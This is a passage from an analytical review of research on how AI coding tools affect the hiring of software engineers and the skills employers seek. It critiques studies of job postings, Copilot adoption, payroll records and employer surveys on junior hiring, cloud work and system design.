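They fitted a straight line to each skill's junior share from October 2021 to October 2022, extended the line to November 2023, and compared the prediction with the actual share.

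| Skill | Actual junior share (%) | Predicted junior share (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 20.9 | 0 | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 16.7 | 13.1 | +3.6 |
| Attention to detail | 25.2 | 23.2 | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.3 | 27.8 | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 16.8 | 33.5 | −16.7 |
| Operations | 14.1 | 31.0 | −16.9 |

Westby and colleagues conclude that the remaining junior jobs shifted towards skills that complement AI, such as problem solving and communication. Of all 100 skills, operations fell furthest below its prediction. For several reasons, the figures are too weak to show that employers now want only experienced people to run software. If that were true, it would be important evidence about which parts of the job AI leaves to humans.

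The junior share of a skill, meaning the percentage of postings naming it that are junior, falls whenever junior postings become a smaller part of all postings, even if no employer changes a requirement. If there are 300 junior and 700 senior postings and half of each name operations, the junior share for operations is 30 percent. If the numbers change to 140 and 860 and half of each still name operations, the share drops to 14 percent.

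The actual junior shares are also close together. Operations, at 14.1 percent, is less than three points below problem solving, at 16.7 percent, and almost level with the junior share of all developer postings a month earlier, 14.5 percent. The large differences come from the predictions, which extend a one-year trend for another 13 months and can be badly wrong. The junior share for interpersonal communication had been falling, so its predicted share was 0 percent, and an ordinary actual share of 20.9 percent counted as the largest gain of any skill.

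It's also unclear what the "operations" label covers. Westby and colleagues don't define it, and it may refer more to running a business than to running software, since "business process" is also among the five skills that fell furthest. A note in the paper describes the figures as the percentage of junior postings that ask for each skill, which would be more useful, but this contradicts the formula in the appendix.

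The paper reports no results for cloud providers, Kubernetes or software architecture. Westby and colleagues list only the five largest gains and the five largest losses. AWS is probably among the 100 skills, since Magrini put it in Lightcast's current top 20 for software engineers. If so, its difference is between +1.75 and −13.5 points, a range consistent with almost any conclusion about cloud skills. The appendix names a few cloud products, such as Amazon's SageMaker, but only in a list of 110 AI and machine learning skills that Westby and colleagues counted as a group.

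System design is part of their explanation, but they don't measure it. They argue that senior developers gain from AI because senior work involves architecture, review and coordination. That may well be right, but they assume it, and their skill data doesn't test it.

Westby and colleagues overstate the fall in junior developer postings that name an AI or machine learning skill. They report a drop of 86.1 percent between October 2022 and October 2024, but the count fell from 1,915 to 1,029, which is 46 percent. They divided the drop by the later number instead of the earlier one. The same error affects senior postings, which fell from 4,338 to 3,934, or 9.3 percent rather than 10.3. Junior AI postings therefore did about as badly as junior developer postings in general, which fell 49 percent between September 2022 and January 2025, so AI skills neither protected junior jobs nor made them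 more vulnerable.

All of the skill results come from before AI agents became common. They cover chatbots and tools that suggested code, when an engineer still had to set up a cloud service by hand or paste in instructions.

### Skills in the wider job market

Studies of all occupations can track skills within the same job more directly, though they aren't specific to software. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes nearly seven million postings by 595 listed US firms from 2022 to 2024. Its 214 occupations include software developers, which Lightcast divides into roles such as software engineer, DevOps engineer and solutions architect.

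The study classed a role as a generative AI role if at least one posting for it after November 2022 mentioned a term such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or "prompt engineer". It then compared how skills changed in these roles and in other roles at the same firm after ChatGPT's release. The share of social skills in generative AI roles fell by 3.4 percent relative to other roles, and the share of cognitive skills didn't change detectably. Many people had expected AI to take over analytical work and leave people with the social side of the job.

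A typical posting listed about as many social skills as before, but their share fell because employers added other skills. Gulati and colleagues sorted these other skills into seven groups, and cloud skills and software architecture would presumably belong to the group that contains information technology. Most of the growth was in finance, human resources and legal skills. Employers added these mainly to non-managerial jobs outside those departments, perhaps because AI lets people handle administrative tasks they used to pass to specialists.

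If AI had led employers to add cloud and design skills to the jobs where they expect people to use it, the group of technology skills should have grown noticeably. Its lack of noticeable growth is the best evidence against a broad effect of that kind, but it isn't decisive for software engineers. Gulati and colleagues don't report developers separately, and a fall in programming languages could hide a rise in cloud skills within the same group. Their main results also held when they left out computing and management jobs, so the pattern doesn't depend on software work.

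The definition of a generative AI role is also loose. Only 29,587 of the postings, about 0.4 percent, mention generative AI, but one mention is enough to classify a role as generative AI at every firm. A title with thousands of postings is much more likely to include a mention than a rare title, so some of the difference between the two groups may be a difference between common and rare jobs.

*Skill Deprioritization*, a paper in *Management Science*, counts job postings that name skills for organizing work at 1,820 listed US firms in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It compares firms in industries whose work overlaps heavily with language models' abilities to firms in less exposed industries. Relative to the less exposed firms, postings naming task division fell by 23 percent, those naming coordination by 21 percent and those naming the handling of operational exceptions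 by 19 percent. Postings naming conflict resolution or assigning people to tasks did not change significantly.

Task division and operational exceptions resemble system design and operations mostly in name. Task division means planning, scheduling and setting priorities for people, whereas a system designer divides work among programs. Operational exceptions include root-cause analysis, which an engineer would use on a failed payment reminder, but also "deviation investigations" and other methods that a factory might use.

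The measure counts postings, so it also falls when a firm advertises fewer jobs of any kind. The declines in coordination and task division remained when total postings were held constant. The results were also similar without firms in information and professional services, two sectors that employ many developers. A separate test around the June 2022 release of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, found no comparable effect. This is unsurprising across whole companies, where few employees write code, and it doesn't show that Copilot had no effect on developer jobs.

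The two skill studies also cast some doubt on Westby and colleagues' finding on problem solving. Gulati and colleagues count problem solving as a cognitive skill, and the cognitive share didn't change. *Skill Deprioritization* places "creative problem-solving" among the operational exceptions, which exposed firms asked for less often. The studies measure different things in different jobs, so they don't refute one another, but together they don't consistently show that AI made employers want more problem solvers.

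*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of an online freelancing platform, reports the share of coding projects that clients tagged "software architecture." It was 3.09 percent before language models came into use and 2.48 percent in a sample from after March 2024. This fall of about a fifth is the opposite of what we would expect if requirements had widened. The evidence is very limited, though, because there is no comparison group and a client who hires a freelancer for a small project rarely needs the design skills that a company wants in a permanent engineer.

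### Total postings, and the arrival of agents

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) found no sign that AI had reduced the demand for workers in general. They compared AI use with job postings in Lightcast data from September 2023 to November 2025. They measured AI use by industry, from a Census Bureau survey of businesses, and by firm, from whether its earlier postings asked for AI skills. Neither measure was associated with fewer postings. Most estimates were slightly positive, but the firm-level ones imply an increase of only 0.04 to 0.13 percent in 2025, which Liu and Webber regard as no effect.

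This is compatible with a fall in junior software jobs, because Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's postings together. A firm that replaced ten developer vacancies with ten sales vacancies would show no change. Their data also begin around when the main comparison by Westby and colleagues ends, so they miss the months in which junior postings lost the most ground. Liu and Webber did not examine skills.

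Their data end just as agents were starting to spread. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied the following months in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. Responses in which the model called an outside tool, for instance to run code or edit a file, rose from 8.5 percent of the text processed in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

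Borri and colleagues estimated how closely each listed US company's share price followed weekly growth in this use of agents. They used this to measure the company's exposure, meaning how much investors expected agents to affect it. They then compared growth in postings before and after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, at the end of September 2025. Exposure had no significant relation to posting growth before the release. In the six months after it, a company one standard deviation more exposed than average had 4.7 percent lower growth in postings.

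The decline was mainly in jobs for less experienced applicants. Growth was 4.5 percent lower for non-senior postings and 4.9 percent lower for jobs asking for less than six years' experience, while senior postings showed no significant change. Postings that expect applicants to use AI tools also hardly changed, but growth in postings without that requirement was 5.2 percent lower, so AI tools probably became a more common requirement at the exposed companies.

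The shift from junior to senior jobs resembles the one Westby and colleagues found after ChatGPT, and the tools can now do much more of the work. But share prices are an indirect measure of exposure and can reflect other expectations about a company. In estimates for the whole period, the largest effect was among health companies, which would be odd if coding agents were the cause. Borri and colleagues also cover every occupation and sort postings by seniority, experience and the use of AI tools, not by cloud or design skills. Their results therefore don't show whether employers ask software engineers for more system design now that agents write much of the code.

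## Whom firms hire after adopting AI coding tools

Hiring records are better evidence than job ads of what firms need after adopting AI, because an employer may never fill a job it advertises. Raymond and Dillon have the most useful hiring records for judging whether AI will take over only part of a software engineering job. They track software engineers separately from systems and infrastructure engineers, at firms that could all buy the same coding assistant. If AI does the coding and people keep the cloud work, firms that buy the assistant should hire fewer software engineers and about as many infrastructure engineers as before.

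### A natural experiment in software sales

The 5,425 firms in Raymond and Dillon's study use GitHub Enterprise, software for managing code. In January 2023, GitHub began selling them a version of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and answers questions about a company's existing code. By June 2025, 62 percent of the firms had bought it. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon in its research division.

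Comparing the firms that bought Copilot with the rest would be misleading because the buyers were larger and had expanded their software engineering teams faster, by 15.6 percent between 2021 and 2022 against 10.3 percent at the other firms. Raymond and Dillon therefore needed a factor that led some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others but was unrelated to the firms' hiring plans.

The study used the dates of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which affected when each firm was offered Copilot. Large companies usually let staff use only software that the purchasing department has approved, and their GitHub contracts come up for review about once a year. GitHub and its customers had fixed these dates before Copilot went on sale. GitHub's salespeople could offer Copilot at a review, so a firm with a review in February 2023 got the offer months before one with a review in November.

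Twelve months after a review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and hiring of technical workers was 0.087 log points lower, or about 8 percent. That 8 percent is an average over all the firms that had a review. Most of them would have bought Copilot by then anyway, or still hadn't bought it. If reviews affect hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall came from the 19.3 percent of firms that bought it because of the review. Dividing the fall by their share gives the effect on those firms:

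−0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45 log points

e^(−0.45) = 0.64

They therefore hired about 36 percent fewer technical workers than they would have without Copilot. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 percent, so the reduction could be close to zero or about two-thirds.

The calculation is wrong if reviews change hiring in some other way. A manager renewing a contract for developer software might, for example, also reconsider how many developers the firm needs. Raymond and Dillon looked at accountants and financial analysts, whose work overlaps with generative AI but not with Copilot, and found no change in hiring for these jobs after a review. This makes it unlikely that reviews coincided with general hiring cuts. But it doesn't rule out managers reconsidering only the number of developers, which wouldn't affect the hiring of accountants and analysts.

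The comparison group also shrinks over time. Contracts run for about 12 months on average, so nearly every firm had probably had a review within a year of Copilot's launch. That leaves few firms without a review to compare with at 12 months, which may be one reason the interval is so wide.

### Software engineers and infrastructure engineers

The table shows Raymond and Dillon's estimates of the changes about a year after a review. The middle column is the average change across all reviewed firms, converted from log points, and the next column is the change at firms that bought Copilot because of the review.

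| Outcome | Change after a review | Change at firms that bought Copilot because of it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −8% | −36% | −3% to −65% |
| Software engineering hires | −9% | −35% | −0.4% to −67% |
| Junior software engineering hires | −13% | −45% | −1% to −85% |
| Systems and infrastructure hires | none detectable | none detectable | not given |
| Code intensity of the average technical hire | −2.5% | −10.9% | not given |

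Dividing by 0.193 does not reproduce all of these figures; for software engineers, for example, it would give 38 percent. Raymond and Dillon measured the later outcomes by quarter instead of by month, and the effect of a review on Copilot purchases was presumably a little larger in those data. The estimate for juniors compares junior with senior hires at the same firm, so it is safest to read the 45 percent as a fall relative to senior hires.

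The pattern is what we would expect if AI replaced coding and spared cloud work, but the evidence that hiring changed differently for the two kinds of engineer is weak. Firms hired 1.66 software engineers for every systems or infrastructure engineer before the reviews and 1.48 afterwards. The p-value for that change is 0.11, so a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine even if Copilot affected both kinds of hiring equally. Infrastructure hiring showed no detectable change, but the estimates are so noisy that it could have fallen substantially.

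Raymond and Dillon also compared roles by code intensity, meaning how much coding each role involved before Copilot's launch. Hiring fell most in the roles with the most coding. After a review, hires fell by a further 3.8 percent for each standard deviation of extra code intensity, which is roughly the difference between an engineer who tests software and one who develops applications.

This pattern was clear only in comparisons that split each occupation into junior and senior jobs. In comparisons of whole occupations, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Being junior made no detectable further difference after controlling for code intensity. Junior infrastructure engineers also didn't lose ground to senior ones. This suggests that firms hired fewer junior software engineers because of the amount of code in those jobs, not because of their rank alone.

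Cloud specialists can become a larger share of a firm's new hires even if the firm doesn't hire more of them. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 software engineers and 60 infrastructure engineers a year. After buying Copilot, it hires 65 software engineers and still hires 60 infrastructure engineers. Infrastructure engineers rise from 38 to 48 percent of its technical hires, and the share of its job postings that name cloud skills would probably rise too.

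Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change after 12 months in the number of technical workers or in how many left. Hiring could still have fallen, because the effect on headcount would be small. Firms in the sample hired about 2.5 percent of their workforce each month. If technical teams hired at the same rate, an 8 percent cut in hiring would mean 0.2 fewer hires a month for every 100 workers, or about 2.4 fewer over a year. The difference would be smaller if hiring fell gradually, and it could easily go undetected in data this noisy. The engineers these firms didn't hire may also have found jobs at other firms.

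The data end in June 2025, and Raymond and Dillon describe their results as early effects from 2023 and 2024. AI agents were not yet common, so AI coding tools did little infrastructure work while infrastructure hiring held up. That is weak evidence about what will happen to infrastructure hiring now that AI agents can do some of the work.

### Why adopters can appear to hire more

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (*Contemporary Economic Policy*, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. It uses LinkedIn and GitHub data and finds that firms with Copilot are about 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because they hire more entry-level engineers. The new hires have about 5 percent more non-programming skills and no fewer coding skills.

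The most likely reason for the disagreement is selection, meaning that firms that buy Copilot already differed from other firms before buying it. Suppose an expanding online shop plans to hire ten engineers and buys Copilot to help them, while a struggling shop plans to hire nobody and doesn't buy it. Even if Copilot reduced the first shop's hires from ten to eight, that shop would still hire eight more engineers than the second.

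This happens in Raymond and Dillon's own data. When they ignored the review dates and compared firms before and after they bought Copilot, software engineering employment was 1.8 percent higher with Copilot. Hiring was also 1.6 to 1.8 percent higher when they compared firms in the same industry or of similar size. But the buyers' software teams were already growing before they bought Copilot, so the simple correlation partly reflects that earlier growth.

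Selection could also explain why the extra hires were mostly entry-level. Raymond and Dillon show that junior hiring rises and falls with the business cycle more than senior hiring does. If growing firms behave like firms in a boom, they will hire a disproportionate number of juniors whether or not they have Copilot.

The two studies also measure different things. A large employer could cut its hiring by a third and still hire someone every month, which would leave its chance of hiring in a given month unchanged. Both results could also be right, but for different firms. The review dates show what happened at firms that bought Copilot because a salesperson called at the right time. Firms that sought it out may have had more new software to build and so more reason to keep hiring.

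I give more weight to the review dates, because they provide a reason for buying Copilot that has little to do with a firm's growth. The finding about skills is harder to dismiss, since it concerns whom firms hired, not how many. It fits the idea that employers with AI want engineers who can do more than write code. But the same selection problem applies, because growing firms may attract applicants with broader backgrounds. "Non-programming skills" could also cover project management or communication as easily as system design, and the 5 percent change is small, equal to one more skill for a new hire with 20 of them.

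### Junior jobs at firms that adopt generative AI

A much larger study also finds a shift away from juniors, though it covers all occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, analyze résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms (3.7 percent) had done so, and they employed about 16 percent of the workers.

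From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and at other firms. It began to fall behind at adopters in early 2023, and within six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. As in Raymond and Dillon's data, the gap in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

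Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a language model to match a sample of job postings to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in the adopters' junior postings, but tasks that senior staff usually do didn't measurably move into those postings to replace them. If the same is true of software, juniors are losing some of their work to AI coding tools without getting more system design work in return.

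Advertising for an integrator is a less direct measure of adoption than buying Copilot. Many firms let their staff use AI without hiring anyone to introduce it, and Hosseini and Lichtinger count those firms as non-adopters. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Both studies take their job histories from Revelio Labs, which collects them from LinkedIn, so any fault in how Revelio classifies junior jobs would affect both.

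### Young developers on the payroll

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll processor ADP. Unlike LinkedIn profiles, these records don't depend on people updating them. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month until June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022.

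Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Software developers are in the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that employment has fallen a lot for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for those slightly older, and grown for the rest. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20 percent fall in employment for young developers and a 15 percent rise in US software job listings.

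Employment can fall like this without layoffs. People leave the 22-to-25 age group within four years, so the group shrinks quickly when firms hire fewer graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI left their employers less often than before, and that the gap in employment came from hiring. For a time, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, possibly because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

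The payroll results can't show whether cloud and design work is safer than coding, because computer network architects and systems administrators are in the same most-exposed group as software developers and programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that experienced workers gained jobs faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. System design is partly that kind of knowledge, but the result is only a correlation across whole occupations.

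### Fewer new coding jobs than expected

Gains among older developers could offset losses among young ones. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) use a monthly household survey to study total coder employment. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7 percent of US workers.

The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. Part of the slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. To remove it, Crane and Soto calculated how fast the number of coders would have grown if it had kept pace with other employment in each industry:

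expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders who work there × growth in the industry's other jobs)

Suppose 60 percent of coders work at software companies, where other jobs shrink by 1 percent, and 40 percent work at banks, where other jobs grow by 2 percent. The expected growth in coding jobs is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 percent. If the number of coders falls by 3 percent instead, the 3.2-point difference must come from something specific to coders.

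Actual growth in coder employment relative to this benchmark dropped by about 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Starting from about 5.8 million coders, a shortfall of 3 percent a year for three years comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs. Many people who would have become coders probably found other work, and the number of coders still grew.

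The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group roughly a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. Their group includes network and database administrators, so, like the payroll data, it mixes people who write software with people who run it.

### AI or the end of a hiring boom

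Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay engineers now for software that will earn money later, so hiring could have slumped without AI, and slumps tend to hit juniors hardest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs by adding a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to rates. The estimated gap barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The test is weak because the measure predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. The gap has kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy no differently at firms that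 adopted AI than at other firms.

Over-hiring is harder to rule out for software. According to Crane and Soto, employment at software publishers grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 10.4 percent a year during it, and has been almost flat since ChatGPT's release. Across the industries that employ the most coders, total employment since 2020 has grown about as much as it would have at its earlier rate, as we would expect if firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and then paused.

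Crane and Soto's benchmark removes the effect of a hiring pause that hits everyone in an industry equally. But if firms had over-hired engineers in particular, the correction would look like a shock specific to coders, and the benchmark wouldn't remove it. A tax change raises the same problem, because from 2022 US firms had to deduct the cost of research and development, including many developers' salaries, over several years instead of at once. Crane and Soto reply that the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less.

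To answer the over-hiring argument, Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms, and their results hardly change. This is good evidence that the gap for young workers in general isn't just a technology slump, but it is weak evidence about developers, who were left out. The pandemic boom accounts for some of the fall in young workers' employment. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its earlier level.

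Other explanations have some support. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap halves to about 9 points. They note that AI may be best at the knowledge degrees teach, so this adjustment could remove part of AI's own effect. Their gap for 2022 to 2024 is also larger than the one in a national survey, 13 points compared with 2, although the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes two studies that cast doubt on AI as the cause. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring, and Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether employers encouraged the use of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the remote-work analysis on payroll data, however,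 AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

Raymond and Dillon's design deals with the business cycle better than any of these. They compare firms in the same months, so a rise in interest rates or a change in tax law affects both groups, and a review date set before Copilot's launch has no obvious connection to how much a firm over-hired in 2021. Their estimates are less precise, however, because they rely on the roughly one-fifth of firms that bought Copilot as a result of a review.

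Interest rates and over-hiring probably contributed more than AI to the slump of 2022 and 2023, but AI is a more convincing explanation for the losses since 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. The gap that Crane and Soto measure also widens noticeably only in mid-2024, although a statistical test dates the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior employment fell from early 2023 and suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. That is possible, but they can't test it with their data.

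## What employers and engineers report about skills

Hiring records show how many engineers a firm hired, but researchers have to ask managers which skills they think are missing and engineers which parts of the job they now give to AI. The answers need careful reading because most respondents are volunteers, survey sponsors often sell something related to the result, and people report what they expect as well as what has happened.

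### Which skills employers are short of

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and sells training and certificates, surveys employers every year. *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) analyzes 400 replies that the foundation collected in February 2026 from people who hire or train IT staff. Respondents rated their organization's "current staffing capacity" in five areas, from significantly understaffed to over-staffed.

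| Area | Understaffed in 2025 (%) | Understaffed in 2026 (%) | Significantly understaffed in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 59 | 47 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity and compliance | 54 | 40 | 11 |
| Cost optimization | 51 | 36 | 13 |
| Platform engineering | 45 | 34 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 47 | 29 | 6 |

Platform engineers build the shared tools that a firm's other developers use to release and run software. Platform engineering, cloud computing and cost control are all cloud and operations work, so, like job postings, the answers show that employers want these skills. But cloud computing has the smallest shortage, and about seven in ten organizations have at least enough cloud staff.

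The shortage shrank in all five areas within a year, by 11 to 18 points. Gerosa and colleagues suggest that organizations have been training their staff. Vacancies are also easier to fill in a weak job market. The 2025 figures come from a different group of 556 people, so some of the change may be due to who answered.

The answers also don't show whether software engineers need these skills. A bank that can't find a cloud specialist would report being understaffed in cloud computing even if its software engineers did no cloud work. The survey doesn't cover system design. Respondents rated eight abilities needed for AI projects and chose between hiring and training in 20 areas of technology, and neither list includes software architecture.

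Among organizations that considered cloud skills a priority, 67 percent planned mainly to train existing staff and 16 percent to hire. Job postings don't capture demand that employers meet through training, so training could explain part of the fall in the share of British vacancies that name cloud skills.

Respondents' preference for training over hiring depends on how the question was asked. When they had to pick one approach for each area, 3.5 times as many chose training as hiring, on average. When they could select several ways of filling gaps in general, 57 percent chose training existing staff and 49 percent chose hiring. The report lists the 3.5-to-1 ratio among its headline findings and recommends more training, which the Linux Foundation sells. It also ranks certificates above degrees as evidence of a candidate's skills, but the difference, 76 to 74 percent, is within the margin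 of error of nearly five points.

### Whether managers think AI adds jobs

Gerosa and colleagues also report that AI had a "net hiring effect" of +28 percent on software development jobs in 2025. This is the share of organizations that said AI had increased their number of developers (40 percent) minus the share that said it had reduced it (12 percent), so it doesn't measure the change in the number of jobs. For example, if three firms each add ten developers and a fourth cuts 2,000, the net hiring effect is +50 percent. Among organizations with at least 20,000 employees, the net effect on total headcount was −4 percent, so total employment could fall while the overall figure stays positive.

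The effect was smaller for IT operations staff, at +17 percent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were replacing coding and sparing operations. It also conflicts with Raymond and Dillon's hiring records, in which Copilot reduced hiring of software engineers but had no detectable effect on infrastructure engineers. The hiring records are better evidence because a manager can only guess how many people the firm would have hired without AI. Some of the managers who credited AI with new jobs may also have been hiring people to build AI products.

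Employers also expect AI to help with more than code. When asked where it would deliver significant value, 55 percent chose software development, and 42 percent chose monitoring and optimizing IT infrastructure, the second most common answer. These hopes don't show that AI can do the work, but they are evidence against the idea that employers see operations as the part of the job that people will keep.

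### A survey and job postings that disagree

A British study got conflicting answers about hiring from its interviews and its survey. *UK tech hiring in transition?* (Straw and Bocock, 2025) draws on focus groups and interviews with 37 people, most of them hiring managers, and a survey of 51 managers and senior leaders. It was funded by the Hg Foundation, a charity that supports technology education. Most people in the focus groups and interviews said their UK tech hiring had fallen significantly since 2022, which matches the halving of tech advertisements that the National Foundation for Educational Research found on the job site Adzuna. But about half of the survey respondents said their hiring had grown over the past three years, and only 23 percent said it had declined.

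Straw and Bocock say their sample skewed the results. They circulated the survey on social media, among companies in the portfolio of the investment firm Hg, and through Boardwave, a network of software executives. Respondents were disproportionately from medium-sized and large organizations with high turnover, whereas most British tech businesses are small. Investors also tend to pick companies they expect to grow. The charts are based on 43 responses, so half of respondents is about 22 people.

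This explanation is convincing because the focus groups and the postings agree, and only the survey differs. Another reason for the difference is that the survey counts firms while Adzuna counts advertisements, so one large employer that stops hiring can remove more advertisements than several growing firms add. Some firms had moved the jobs abroad. One participant said their company had built a technology center in India and cut British recruitment for many of these roles by at least half in three years.

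The respondents' forecasts have the same weakness. Seventy-three percent of those whose hiring had grown expected it to keep growing, and 70 percent of those whose hiring had fallen expected it to keep falling. They seem to have assumed that their own recent experience would continue. Only 14 percent, or six people, expected to hire more cloud specialists, against 60 percent for AI and machine learning. Yet focus group participants named cloud engineers, DevOps engineers and solution architects, who design systems, among the jobs still in demand. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and a firm that hires no more cloud specialists may still expect its developers to know AWS.

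The interviews are more useful for understanding why requirements grow. British tech advertisements increasingly mention qualifications, but most of the managers said that degrees had become less valuable to them. Some said that employers screen by degree when too many people apply, and one had received more than 600 applications within 24 hours. Their accounts are firsthand evidence of the effect that Modestino and co-authors found after the 2008 financial crisis. The managers were describing degrees, but a manager with 600 applications could filter by AWS experience in the same way.

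Surveys and postings agree more closely on communication. It became more common in software engineering postings between 2015 and 2026, and managers told Straw and Bocock that it is the basis for the other personal skills they look for. The managers still assumed that developers could code, although some roles that use AI coding agents seemed to require less detailed coding knowledge.

### What employers test in interviews

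In a system design interview, the candidate explains how to build a large software system. An interviewer might ask for the design of a reminder service with 20 million customers, then ask what happens when the email provider's servers stop responding. Companies have usually reserved these interviews for experienced engineers. If AI had made coding easier and left design skills scarce, we might expect employers to start asking juniors design questions or to drop their coding tests.

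Straw and Bocock describe a typical hiring process with two parts. A technical test or scenario assesses coding and other technical skills and, increasingly, how well applicants explain what they have done. Interviews and group tasks assess problem solving, teamwork and whether the person would fit in. They mention no separate design round for candidates at any level. Coding tests were still common in 2025.

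Managers said they could learn less from written applications, because ChatGPT can produce a good one, and that they were setting more problem-solving tasks. A design question would suit that purpose, but so would many other exercises. Gerosa and colleagues asked employers how they judge technical skills, but offered only four factors and didn't ask about interviews. Experience in earlier jobs came first, at 93 percent, and examples of project work second, at 87 percent. To find out whether design rounds have spread, researchers would need records of interviews at the same firms before and after they adopted AI tools.

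### What expert users of AI say developers need

*What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is based on a mid-2024 workshop with eight developers who used AI heavily. Most of the research team work at Google, but the eight developers came from other companies. The developers listed the goals they pursued with AI, broke them into tasks, and wrote down the skills each task required. Thirteen Google developers helped prepare the workshop and check the results, which cover 12 goals and 75 tasks.

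Kam and colleagues sorted the skills into four domains:

- using generative AI
- core software engineering
- related engineering fields, such as cybersecurity
- knowledge outside engineering, such as what customers want

Core software engineering includes coding and testing, judging whether software is ready for production, and "good system design", which means understanding different architectures and weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Cloud skills are not a separate domain, and the need for them depends on the employer. For example, a developer who only builds prototypes of web pages may not need to know how systems scale.

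The study also describes developers using this knowledge to work out what information the AI needs, write the request, check the answer, steer the AI towards a better one, and edit and document the result. Suppose the engineer asks an AI tool to make the payment reminders restart safely after a failure. She has to know that a restart can send duplicates before she can mention the problem. She then has to be able to tell whether the proposed design risks sending a reminder twice or not at all. Kam and colleagues conclude that future developers will need the skills of today's senior developers.

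That supports the claim that engineers need design skills, but not the inference that people will keep doing the design work themselves. The experts in the workshop were already using AI for design and operations. Of the 75 tasks, 58 involved planning, 42 coding and 27 keeping systems running, with many tasks counted more than once. Developers asked AI to compare technical solutions, trace faults in running systems and predict where a system might fail. They needed design knowledge to direct and check this work, but they would need less of it if AI's designs needed less checking.

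The selection of participants also limits the conclusion. Developers qualified only if AI had a "major" or "transformative" effect on their work, and Kam and colleagues didn't compare them with less skilled developers using the same tools. They started the discussion with Google's own list of 30 development goals, and the panel chose 11 of these and added two. The workshop took place before AI agents became common, and it shows what a few enthusiasts believed they needed at the time.

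In *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering*, a forecast from European industry and universities, Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues (2025) also expect developers to write less code and spend more time breaking problems into tasks for AI and checking the results. Some of them had seen the amount of code at their companies double or triple within a year. But the group also expects AI to take over most testing and quality checks once it is reliable enough, so the work they predict for developers may be temporary.

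### What engineers give to AI and what they keep

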